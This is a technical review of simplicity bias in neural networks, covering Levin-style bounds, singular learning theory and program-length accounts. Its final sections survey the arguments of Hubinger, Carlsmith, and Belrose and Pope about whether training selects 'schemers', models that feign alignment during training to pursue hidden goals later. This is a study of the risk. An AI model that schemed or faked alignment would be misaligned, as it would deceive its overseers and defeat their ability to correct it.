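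This preference persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. In another dataset, one coordinate predicted the label with a single threshold, except for the 10 per cent of points in a middle zone, where it gave no information about the label. Guessing on those points gives 95 per cent accuracy. Each of the other coordinates predicted the label perfectly, but the label alternated across seven bands. Networks trained on the banded coordinates alone reached 100 per cent. When the noisy coordinate was included, they ignored all the others and got between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent on test data, even after an extensive search over SGD's settings.

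The same networks classified between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent of the training examples correctly, which is impossible using the noisy coordinate alone, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. Listing the exceptions takes about one bit for each point in the middle zone, so the list grows with the training set. The banded rule needs only five more boundaries than the single threshold, which is perhaps a couple of hundred bits however many examples there are, so it is the shorter description when the training set is large. The simplicity bias of these networks is therefore a bias toward straight boundaries, which can conflict with a bias toward short descriptions.

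Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, where training makes the weight on the simple coordinate roughly √d times larger than the weight on the more complex one, and d is the number of inputs. Combining several networks or training on adversarial images did not make the networks use the complex features. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same happens on ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies use partly artificial datasets because no one had a general definition of a feature. They propose a definition for networks with one hidden layer.

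Mingard and colleagues reply, as they did about training settings, that Shah's arguments mostly concern how to improve a network that already generalizes. That works for the noisy coordinate, where the networks still got about 95 per cent right, but not for the digits and photographs, where accuracy falls to the level of guessing when the digit no longer matches the photograph. A limit on test error that assumes the test data come from the same source as the training data does not rule out this failure.

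Weakening the bias can help in such cases. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits beside a coloured band, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks that compute simple functions when their weights are random relied on the colour. As the preferred complexity rose, the networks relied more on the digit, but past a certain point accuracy on the digit fell again.

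### How the amount of data changes the choice

In Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, the amount of training data decides which feature wins. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can send a model and then whatever extra bits are needed to correct its predictions:

total bits = L(p) + N × (average bits per label under p).

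Here L(p) is the description length of model p. The first term is fixed and the second grows with N, so a complex but accurate model beats a simple but inaccurate one only when there are enough data.

Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to correct, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1. Their totals are equal at 1,900/0.4 = 4,750 examples, and the shape rule has the smaller total beyond that. Suppose a third rule recognizes where each photograph was taken and exploits local quirks, taking 10,000 bits and leaving 0.02 bits per label. Its total falls below the shape rule's after 8,000/0.08 = 100,000 examples. If colour and local quirks are both unreliable in new places, the network is trustworthy there only when trained on between 4,750 and 100,000 examples.

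Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large. Each image also had a colour that partly matched the label and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to the digit's shape in one set-up, and from shape to the watermarks in the other. When the colour was less reliable, the first switch happened with less training data, and when the bank of watermarks was larger, the second needed more. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though the networks changed gradually where the theory predicts a sudden switch.

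The noisy coordinate in Shah's experiment also leaves about 0.1 bits per label to correct, so a banded rule is favored only once there are ten examples for every extra bit it needs. A complex feature can take far less data to learn on its own than to displace a simple one.

To measure L(p) in these experiments, Marty and colleagues train the network on a growing set of examples that contain only one useful feature, and add up how much worse it predicts the next labels than it does once it has finished learning. This is not an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity in the sense of the length of a compressed string. A feature counts as simple if this kind of network learns it from few examples, so the same feature can be simple for one architecture and complex for another. The prediction is therefore partly a comparison of a network with itself, since its behaviour on one feature at a time is used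 to forecast its choice between them. Pretraining can also make a feature simpler, because a network that has already learned to recognize shapes needs fewer further bits to use them, and should stop relying on the colour shortcut with less data.

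## 2019 to 2026: disputes over what the algorithmic theory explains

Many networks with random weights favour some simple functions. Sampling supports this, as do proofs for wide networks and the perceptron. Louis (2024) separates this claim from the claim that the parameter-function map is the main source of a network's bias and the optimizer makes only small corrections. Someone can accept both claims and still doubt that algorithmic information theory explains the bias towards simple functions.

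### Constants as large as the strings

Dingle and colleagues proved that P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)+c). The constant c accounts for the length of the routine that tabulates the map's outputs and decodes a codeword. In the seven-input experiment, every function is a string of 128 bits. A program can contain that string and print it, so no function has a complexity much above 128 bits. If c is 150, the upper limit on P(x) is above 1 for every function. The theorem would then have held whatever the experiment found, even if half of all random networks had computed the same patternless function.

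The value of c is unknown because it depends on the choice of universal machine, but in an ordinary programming language the routine would be longer than 128 bits. The 2018 plots could therefore test only the ansatz, with its adjustable a and b, and not the theorem.

The objection weakens as networks grow, because c stays the same while the strings get longer. Suppose c is 1,000 and the network has 20 yes/no inputs, so that each function is a string of about a million bits. A function that comes up once in a billion draws has a probability of about 2^(−30), so its complexity is at most about 1,030 bits. Only about 2^1,031 of the 2^1,048,576 possible functions are that simple, so almost all functions must come up less often than that. The theorem is still too coarse to explain the seven-input data, where the probabilities fell steadily over a range of complexities that may be smaller than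 c.

The theory also does not imply that any particular map is biased, as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge. They argue by analogy that networks should be biased, because RNA folding and other maps with short descriptions are. But description length cannot explain why a ReLU network's prior is much more strongly biased than a chaotic tanh network's, since the two networks have descriptions of almost the same length. The proofs for wide networks explain this difference better, because they trace the bias to how similar each layer makes the responses to different inputs.

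The algorithmic argument adds a prediction about the direction of the bias, since a map with a short description can favour only outputs with short descriptions. This is a reason to expect the same pattern in RNA and in neural networks, which share no mechanism.

### Five measures of complexity

Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined for strings, so applying it to a function requires listing the function's outputs in some order of its inputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues used numerical order, from 0000000 to 1111111. They acknowledge that the order is not a feature of the function, but argue that any order with a short description has a negligible effect. For Kolmogorov complexity, this is right up to a constant, because a short program can convert between two simple orders. A typical order of 128 inputs takes about 716 bits to describe, and using it would make almost any simple function look random.

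Lempel-Ziv complexity is more sensitive. For example, seven functions each copy one of the seven inputs. Copying the last input gives 0101…, and copying the first gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones. Both strings split into three words, so C_LZ is 7 × 3 = 21. Copying any of the other five inputs gives four words and a C_LZ of 28. With a = 1, the bound is therefore 128 times higher for copying the first or last input than for copying any of the others. But a fully connected network whose weights all come from the same distribution computes each of the seven functions equally often, because its inputs are interchangeable.

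The 2018 appendix compares Lempel-Ziv complexity with four other measures. The table applies all five definitions to three functions of seven inputs. (For the formula, the paper counts operations instead of terms.)

| Measure | Always no | Copy the last input | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 7 | 21 | 91 |
| Entropy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Terms in the shortest formula that joins ANDs with ORs | 0 | 1 | 64 |
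| Generalization complexity: share of one-flip neighbours with a different answer, plus the same share for two flips | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Critical sample ratio: share of inputs where some single flip changes the answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Entropy and the critical sample ratio give parity the same score as copying one input, although random wide networks almost never compute parity when there are many inputs. Generalization complexity separates the two, but it gives both parity and a typical random function a score of about 1. Only the Lempel-Ziv measure reflects some of parity's regularity, since a random 128-bit string usually scores well above parity's 91.

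In a sample of 10^8 random networks, the five complexity measures correlated with one another across functions, and functions with high probability scored low on all of them. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of one compressor. Valle Pérez and colleagues leave open which measure best captures the regularities of real data.

They also found that networks do well on some targets with the maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity. Those targets came from random networks, so they were not truly random but had structure that the compressor missed. From this, they conclude that the networks' preference reflects a stronger notion of complexity than Lempel-Ziv. In his Oxford thesis, Mingard uses one candidate that is closer to how networks work. He measures a function's complexity in a discrete model of a network by the length of its shortest formula of the kind in the table, which corresponds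 to the smallest weights that can compute the function.

### Pseudorandom functions

A pseudorandom function is a fast rule with a short secret key whose outputs no fast procedure can tell apart from coin tosses. Ciphers are built to behave this way. A cipher with a 128-bit key, run on every 20-bit input, can produce a string of about a million yes/no answers. The cipher's code and the key describe that string in perhaps a few thousand bits, but every measure in the table would give it about the same complexity as a random string.

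A large enough network can compute a pseudorandom function, because networks of moderate size can reproduce any logic circuit of moderate size. But random weights will almost never produce one. Flipping one input bit changes a pseudorandom function's answer about half the time, and De Palma and colleagues proved that functions this sensitive are very rare in wide ReLU networks. Training on examples will not find the function either, because a network that predicted unseen answers better than chance would be a fast way to distinguish those answers from coin tosses, which pseudorandomness rules out.

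This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, which sets no lower limit on the probability of a simple output. Valle Pérez and colleagues even treat it as support for their account, since the practical bound requires maps that rarely produce pseudorandom outputs. But it weakens the claim that program length is what matters, because the networks' behaviour matches the estimators where the two measures differ.

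Smoothness is an alternative to description length as a measure of simplicity. Zhang and colleagues point out that measures based on description length are hard to apply to neural functions. They proposed the "effective degree", which is based on how sharply a network's output bends between pairs of inputs. It also tracked grokking in a network that learned division modulo 97 from 30 per cent of the cases.

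Smoothness in its simplest form is too weak to explain why networks generalize. The 2018 appendix considers a Gaussian process that only requires nearby inputs to get similar answers. If "nearby" means within half the range of each pixel, an image of 784 pixels has 2^784, or about 10^236, separate regions, and the prior lets each region take either label independently. A training set of 10,000 images then gives no information about the regions that contain none of those images. Methods like this did poorly on high-dimensional data, so networks must favour something more specific than local smoothness. Valle Pérez and colleagues did not test this argument by experiment.

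Another proposal replaces program length with computing time. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) models learned systems as probability distributions that a fast procedure can compute using a fixed body of extra information, and requires every output to have some minimum probability, which the final step of a language model guarantees. The extra information can be long, which suits networks with billions of weights better than a preference for short programs does. But ciphers are also fast to compute, so speed alone does not separate the functions networks learn from those they cannot.

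### Simple according to which code

Sterkenburg raises a more general objection. Any probability distribution can be turned into a code in which an output with probability P takes about −log₂ P bits, so every prior favours the functions that are short in its own code. If a network's prior gave parity a probability of 1/2, its code would describe parity in one bit, and the network would be biased towards simplicity in that code. The claim that a network prefers simple functions is therefore informative only if the code is chosen independently of the network.

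Sterkenburg discusses the 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, which notes a "qualitative similarity" between their networks and Solomonoff induction. He accepts that it is interesting, and possibly significant, for a prior to resemble that of a popular compressor and generally match real data, but he rejects the inference to a universal preference for simplicity. He argues that for any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on its resources so that the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's.

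Solomonoff's predictor also owes its guarantee to giving some weight to every computable hypothesis, and Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity adds anything to this. No computable predictor can have the same guarantee, by an argument that goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1963. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence by giving each option a probability, including a trained network used as a predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the program gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the program is, yet the program never does better than a coin toss on it.

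The Oxford group's empirical claim holds up against this objection. The group did not pick its code to suit networks, since it had already used the Lempel-Ziv measure on RNA. The measure could also have failed to match the networks, as it did with random matrix maps. However, the link to Solomonoff's guarantees fails, because they apply to a predictor that no computer can run. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues had suggested that networks might "intrinsically approximate universal induction", but said this needed more theoretical work.

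The no-free-lunch theorems show that no bias beats guessing on average over all possible functions. The usual reply is that almost all of these functions are incompressible noise, whereas real data have structure. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter that if a learner always picks the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, its error grows with the complexity of the target. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) proves a version of this for neural networks. If the data contain no noise and come from a short program in a simple language that the paper defines, then among the networks that fit the data, the one with the shortest description has a low test error with high probability. The theorem does not show that training finds this network.

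Structure in the data also does not guarantee that a network will use it. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, networks ignored banded coordinates that followed a short rule and relied on a noisier coordinate with a single threshold. Sterkenburg recommends working out which kinds of data suit a network's assumptions, as one would for any other learning method.

### Degenerate weights

Singular learning theory offers a different explanation of why some functions take up more of weight space than others. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet, a mathematician, explains that "singular" refers to the failure of assumptions that classical statistics makes about a model. Classical theory requires different parameters to give different models, but in a neural network one can always change the weights in some directions without changing the function.

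Two models with the same number of weights can differ greatly in how often random weights give a nearly correct solution. For example, one model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, another computes w₁w₂x, and the correct output is always 0 for both. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared errors are w₁² + w₂² and w₁²w₂². The first model is exactly right only when both weights are zero, while the second is right when either weight is zero. With both weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the error is below one millionth for about 8 in 10 million draws of the first model and about 8 in 1,000 draws of the second, a 10,000-fold difference.

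As the tolerated error ε shrinks, the volume of good weights shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1 for the first model and 1/2 for the second. In an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of weights, but degenerate models can have a much smaller λ. Over N examples, learning adds about λ log₂ N bits to a Bayesian learner's total prediction error, so the learner needs fewer examples to learn a solution with a small λ.

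This account explains a large volume by the geometry of the weights, without referring to programs or compression, so one could accept it and regard the algorithmic theory as unnecessary. But a small λ does not by itself show that a function has a short description. The main theorems also assume that all the data come independently from one source and, strictly speaking, that there are infinitely many data points.

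### From volume to program length

Several online posts try to connect the two theories. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, by Lucius Bushnaq, starts from programs of a fixed length. Suppose a 30-bit program does its job and never reads what follows it. Of all 100-bit programs, 2^70 begin with those 30 bits, a share of 2^(−30). Choosing a 100-bit program uniformly at random therefore favours behaviour that a short program can produce, with no explicit preference for simplicity. Bushnaq suggests that weight settings are like programs, and that weights that don't affect the output are like the unread bits.

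In February 2025, Bushnaq's *Proof idea* proposed that Bayesian learning on recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory. He asked readers not to take the sketch too seriously yet. A comment on *Proof idea* pointed out that Solomonoff's argument sums over a list of hypotheses, whereas networks have a continuum of weights. The textbook way of replacing the sum with an integral uses approximations that fail for degenerate networks.

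Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, published that September, proves a bound without those approximations. Choose any weight setting w\*. Let s be the share of all allowed weight settings whose predictions stay within ε bits of those of w\* on every possible input. Then a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over the weights satisfies

total loss over N labels ≤ log₂(1/s) + Nε + total loss of w\*.

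The learner's total loss is −log₂ of the probability that the average over all weight settings assigns to the whole list of labels. Dropping the settings that are not close to w\* from this average cannot raise that probability. The remaining settings make up a share s of the total, and each assigns the labels at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability under w\*. The average is therefore at least s × 2^(−Nε) times the probability under w\*, so the learner's loss is at most the loss of w\* plus Nε plus −log₂ s. If s is 2^(−1,000) and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 1,100 bits more than w\* over 100,000 labels, or 0.011 bits per label.

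The proof does not assume that the examples come from one source, so the bound still applies if the pictures change from animals outdoors to animals indoors. It covers a learner that sees the correct label after every prediction and updates on it. This learner may start with a rule that fails indoors, but its total extra loss stays within the bound. If someone trains a network on outdoor pictures and then deploys it without further learning, the bound allows up to 1,100 bits of extra loss on each indoor picture, which is too loose to be useful.

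Program length does not appear in this result. It holds for any w\*, whether or not the function has a short description, and linking the two requires further claims that Bushnaq states as conjectures:

- Conjecture 1: a learner that averages over programs does about as well as one that averages over a network's weights, apart from a fixed cost for describing the network. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since a program can simulate a network.
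- Conjecture 2: a learner that averages over a network's weights does about as well as one that averages over programs, apart from a fixed cost. Any function with a short, efficient program would then be cheap for the network to learn.

Conjecture 2 would provide something close to the lower bound that the 2018 theory lacks, but Bushnaq thinks it is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave like random programs. The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a computer with limited memory, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps.

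He tried to prove the conjecture for such transformers, but the unused weights were an obstacle. Unlike unread bits, which cannot affect a program, unused weights can disturb the computation unless other weights suppress them. His constructions therefore multiplied the program's length by a factor above 1. With a factor of 2, each extra bit of program would cut the guaranteed volume to a quarter instead of a half. The parity function, which has a short program but a tiny probability, is also evidence against the conjecture for ordinary wide networks.

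Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, looks inside trained networks and hypothesizes that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of small pieces, each of which handles only a few inputs.

One of Furman's main examples is grokking in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the possible pairs. By the time it answered the remaining pairs correctly, the network was representing each number as a point on a circle and adding numbers by adding angles. Researchers traced these steps in the weights and checked them by disabling parts of the network. A lookup table would need 12,769 entries, so the network had found a much shorter solution. But Furman notes that the set-up used heavy regularization, so the architecture's own bias may not have been responsible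 for the short solution.

Furman acknowledges that such cases do not show that networks always learn this way or consistently prefer simplicity, and do not explain why gradient descent would find such programs efficiently. His hypothesis also has no agreed measure of program length. Every setting of a given network's weights takes the same number of bits to write down, so a program's length has to be defined by how the network uses its weights.

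Clean results like the one for modular addition are rare, and most networks look messy inside. Furman responds with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists probe single transistors in a games console's processor and see no program, although the chip is running one. This is a good reason not to read too much into failed searches, but it also means that a messy network cannot be evidence against the hypothesis until someone specifies what a learned program should look like.

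## 2022 to 2026: arguments about which goals training selects

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI have used the bias towards simple functions to predict which goals trained systems will pursue. If training produces a system that pursues goals, many different goals could lead to the same behaviour in training, so the training data alone cannot determine which one the system ends up with. The result must depend partly on the inductive bias, as it did for the eight functions that fitted the same five answers.

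*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022), the transcript of a talk, describes a network trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training set perfectly, but when the colours are swapped, the network consistently sorts by colour.

Hubinger is mainly concerned with two models that are much harder to tell apart. One does what its trainers want because it shares their goal. The other has a different goal, understands that it is in training, and does what the trainers want so that it can pursue its own goal later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. Joe Carlsmith, whose 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines the idea at length, calls such a model a schemer. Because both models behave identically in training, Hubinger argues that we can predict which one to expect only from the inductive bias.

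### How much the path matters

A prior over functions can predict the outcome of training only if the path training takes doesn't matter much. Hubinger considers two extremes. With high path dependence, the result depends on the order in which a network acquires its abilities, and repeated runs can end at different functions. As evidence, he cites copies of the language model BERT that differed widely on new tests after fine-tuning on the same data. With low path dependence, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. As evidence for this, he cites grokking and the finding by Mingard and colleagues that SGD finds functions about as often as random sampling does. He leans slightly towards low path dependence.

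He describes that finding as a comparison of final sets of weights, and suggests that a normal distribution over the weights explains most of the inductive bias. But Mingard and colleagues compared answers on small sets of test inputs, and later tests often found a gap between SGD and random sampling. So the finding only weakly supports ignoring the training path when the outcome is a goal rather than a set of digit labels.

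Hubinger also has an argument for the high path dependence case. Suppose a model wants gold coins within each training episode, but its idea of a gold coin is slightly wrong. SGD could correct the idea step by step, or it could make the model want gold coins for all time, which would give the model a reason to work out what the trainers want and do it. He thinks the second change is simpler and improves performance sooner. The argument concerns how large each training step is and how much it improves performance, so the simplicity bias bound has no bearing on it.

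### Counting goals and measuring them

For low path dependence, Hubinger compares three kinds of model using an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible. A model with the trainers' goal built in is like Jesus, who follows the Bible because he has the same values as God. A model with a pointer to that goal is like Martin Luther, who follows the Bible because he wants to do whatever it says. A model that schemes is like Blaise Pascal, who follows the Bible because he expects punishment if he doesn't, whatever else he may want.

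Hubinger then counts the models of each kind. There is essentially one Jesus, since only one set of values matches God's. There are several Luthers, because there are several equivalent ways to point to the Bible. There are a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal. If training picks something like a random model among those that behave well, it will probably pick a Pascal.

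His second version measures complexity instead of counting. He treats a model as three parts:

complexity of the model = complexity of its world model + complexity of its planning procedure + complexity of its goal.

All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so only their goals differ. A model like Jesus must contain the whole training objective, however complicated. A model like Luther must contain a pointer that picks out the right objective in every situation. A schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as making paperclips. A more complicated training objective makes the first two models more complicated but not the schemer, so Hubinger expects training to select schemers when the objective is complicated enough.

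Schemers need extra computation, because they must work out each time that doing what the trainers want serves their own goal. Hubinger doubts that this disadvantage is enough to prevent scheming. In an experiment with translation models, the smallest model that could fit the training data had the worst test performance. He takes this as evidence that selecting for little computation makes networks generalize badly, so he expects developers to move towards a stronger simplicity bias and a weaker speed bias.

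He does not claim to know how large the advantage of schemers is, and describes alignment as "some number of bits underwater". Ten bits would mean that schemers are favoured by a factor of about 1,000, which he thinks a modest change to training might overcome. Ten thousand bits would mean a factor of about 10^3,010 and might require a fundamentally different kind of training.

### Carlsmith's doubts about counting

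Carlsmith sets out the counting argument for a model trained to collect gold coins. If a model scores highly in training and isn't a schemer, its goal must be quite specific: to collect gold coins in the episode, to do something that almost always coincides with that, or to get the reward itself. A high-scoring schemer could have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode. There are therefore "more" schemers that score highly, so other things being equal we should expect the model to be a schemer.

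Carlsmith calls the direct step from the count to the conclusion the "strict counting argument" and does not rely on it. The step works if SGD is equally likely to pick each model, but SGD may prefer one whole class to another. Similarly, if Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and we don't know which food he prefers, the ratio is some evidence that he ate at a Chinese restaurant, but the odds are less than ten to one because he may prefer Mexican food.

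Carlsmith also points out that a very large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals can be easy to overcome. If the ratio is 2^100 to 1 and each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset it, and a large training run has far more steps than that. This works only if training rewards non-schemers more than schemers. He thinks it could, because schemers spend computation on extra reasoning that they could otherwise use for the task.

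A deliberately weaker version, the "hazy" counting argument, does persuade him. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score highly, so the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids schemers. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal.

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report "Scheming AIs" distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect which goals SGD selects. In the "contributors to reward" frame, SGD selects only for reward, and simplicity helps because a simpler goal takes up fewer parameters and leaves more for other uses. In the "extra criteria" frame, SGD also selects for simplicity itself, so the simpler of two models with equal reward is more likely. The Oxford group's prior belongs to the second frame because it favours simple functions before training starts.

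### The Levin bound in a footnote

Carlsmith complains that arguments about simplicity are often vague about what the word means. It can mean the length of a program that does the same job as the network, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity, or the number of parameters the network uses for the job, which is the meaning he prefers. He warns against using "simpler" to mean just "more probable to begin with", because that makes it true by definition that simple models are more probable.

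Carlsmith mentions the Oxford work as possible evidence that SGD selects for simple functions, relying on Mingard's account of what Carlsmith calls the Levin bound. He writes that he hasn't "investigated this in any depth", and in a footnote he suspects the bound is trivial. His reason resembles Sterkenburg's objection that, for any distribution, the probable functions are simple in a code built to fit that distribution. He finds the sampling experiments more substantive because they use an independent measure of simplicity.

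His suspicion is right about the first half of the 2018 proof, which measures complexity relative to the map itself. The second half removes the map from the exponent, which works only for maps with short descriptions, and for those maps the result is not trivial. Carlsmith's paraphrase, that a function's prior "decreases exponentially" with its complexity, is too strong, because only the upper bound on the prior decreases.

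### How much a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith then estimates the size of the schemer's advantage, assuming that only the goals differ. He considers a model with a trillion parameters that uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters on average. If a schemer's goal took a single parameter, leaving honesty out of the goal would save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model.

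Even that estimate is too generous, because every model in the comparison needs to understand honesty, including the schemer that pretends to be honest. The comparison should therefore count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Suppose the model's concepts are in a numbered list and the goal is stored as a position on the list. If there are 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit number can pick out any of them. At one parameter per bit, storing that number takes 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of a trillion-parameter model.

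Schemers could still have an advantage in this picture. Suppose the list puts simpler concepts first, with the trainers' goal at position 12,634 and the reward at 35,364. Pointers to them would take 14 and 16 bits. If one of the first 100 concepts could serve as a schemer's goal, a pointer to it would take at most 7 bits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best form of the simplicity argument, although he doubts the picture of pointers and lists and expects the real differences to be very small.

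Whether these savings are small depends on the frame. In the "contributors to reward" frame, the advantage is negligible, because fifty parameters out of a trillion can hardly affect reward. In the "extra criteria" frame, the function's probability matters, not the share of the network it takes up. If the probability of a model halved with each additional bit, 50 bits would change it by a factor of about 10^15. Comparing the saving with the size of the model therefore answers the objection only in the first frame.

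Carlsmith raises three other problems for the simplicity argument:

- Scheming requires reasoning about reward and about when to act, and this reasoning may itself take extra parameters.
- If SGD strongly favours simple goals and the path doesn't matter, we should expect the simplest long-term goal of all. Suppose that is "maximize hydrogen". A model trained to collect gold coins should then end up wanting hydrogen, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He finds this implausible.
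- If SGD kept simplifying a schemer's goal, the goal would not survive training. The model would then have less reason to scheme in order to protect it.

He also notes that a preference for simple functions helps networks model the world because the world has simple patterns. There is no similar reason for preferring simple goals, unless some goals are objectively correct. Overall, he thinks schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but the difference may be quite small.

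### The same argument for overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published a much more sweeping criticism, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, in February 2024. They argue that the same reasoning implies neural networks should overfit, when in fact they usually generalize. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so by this reasoning we should expect SGD to find one, other things being equal.

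Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. With 10^8 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these fit all the training problems. The share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the network learned to generalize.

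Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks to do badly outside the training set. On a two-class task, these networks classified almost all the training examples correctly but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. An ordinary network trained by SGD scored 98.5 per cent on new examples, and many of the poisoned networks had weights close to its weights.

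Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre, and we know nothing else about them. If all side lengths are equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is below half a metre is 1/2. If all volumes are equally likely, the chance is 1/8, since such a cube has a volume below 1/8 of a cubic metre. The principle likewise gives different answers when applied to goals, functions or weight settings.

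Belrose and Pope also reject the picture of a model with a separate slot for its goal. Suppose a hospital system asks a language model for many possible plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. Its "inner objective" is to avoid lawsuits. Yet asking for more and more plans would produce ones that happen to exploit flaws in the scoring program, such as telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than cunning schemes against lawsuits. The system's behaviour depends on how its parts interact, so knowing the objective is not enough to predict it. Belrose and Pope regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behaviour, and think they are easier to predict from the behaviour in the training data.

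On simplicity, they give two reasons to think the biases of real networks work against scheming. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. Networks are also biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues show it can escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

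These two reasons refer to real networks, but neither leads to a number. A model that writes out its reasoning can carry out many steps in sequence, even if each pass through the network is shallow. The proofs about sensitivity to small changes concern random weights and flipped input bits, while a language model must learn that adding the word "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. Training can therefore overcome the preference when the data require it. It is unclear what happens in situations the data don't cover, but the preference may well matter there.

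### Replies: restaurants, programs and weights

Carlsmith agreed that his reasoning would once have led people to expect overfitting, but did not think that this discredits it. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, along with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. If we learn that Bob went golfing last week, we know that he does not choose leisure activities by how many venues each has, but we learn little about where he eats. Similarly, the absence of overfitting tells us about scheming only if we know which property SGD prefers and whether schemers have it. The obvious candidate is simplicity, which leads back to the simplicity argument.

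Belrose and Pope had anticipated that step with another parody. They argued that a preference for simplicity should also predict overfitting, because an overfitting network can compute a very simple function outside the training set, such as always answering zero. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and switching to a different function everywhere else doesn't seem simple.

A calculation supports him. A program that adds correctly on the 992 training pairs and outputs zero on all the others must include a list of those pairs. There are about 2^17,900 ways to choose 992 pairs from 10^8, so for a typical training set the list takes about 17,900 bits. A program that adds every pair doesn't need the list. The parody fails because it counts only the complexity of the function outside the training set, while most of the bits are needed to specify which pairs are in the set.

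Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, whereas the counting arguments he favours had always been about programs or weight settings. He said that counting functions is never sound. Suppose the data are points on a straight line. Only one function is the line, while many functions memorize the points and do something else in between. But many programs compute the line, since one can take the shortest and add comments or other material that has no effect. Programs that memorize must use those bits to list points, so there are far fewer of them for each function.

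The reasoning behind Guess-and-Check shows that counting programs resolves the parody for addition. Suppose the shortest program for addition is 300 bits long, so a random program computes addition with probability at least 2^(−300). A function that gets at least half of all sums wrong fits 992 random examples with probability at most 2^(−992). After the 992 examples, all such functions together have posterior probability at most about 2^(−692), averaged over training sets. If we count programs, we should therefore expect the learner to generalize, even though almost all the functions that fit the data fail to generalize.

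A program that memorizes its training data needs more bits for each example, so more data make it less probable. A schemer works out the right answer from its knowledge of what the trainers want, so it needs no extra bits for additional examples. The failure of the overfitting argument therefore doesn't show that a counting argument over programs would fail for schemers.

In later comments on the essay by Belrose and Pope, one writer described counting and simplicity as two views of the same thing. A specification that begins "the goal is" and leaves the rest to chance is shorter than one that says "the goal is helpfulness", and it covers a huge number of goals. Another commenter asked what counting adds once everything is weighted by simplicity. It seems to add very little, except as a reminder to sum over all the members of a class instead of comparing only the simplest.

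### Whether program priors describe networks

Belrose replied to Hubinger that a prior over programs has nothing to do with deep learning. Solomonoff induction is physically impossible to carry out, and SGD adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. She proposed using the neural network Gaussian process, the infinite-width calculation that the Oxford group relies on, and challenged Hubinger to make a counting argument with it.

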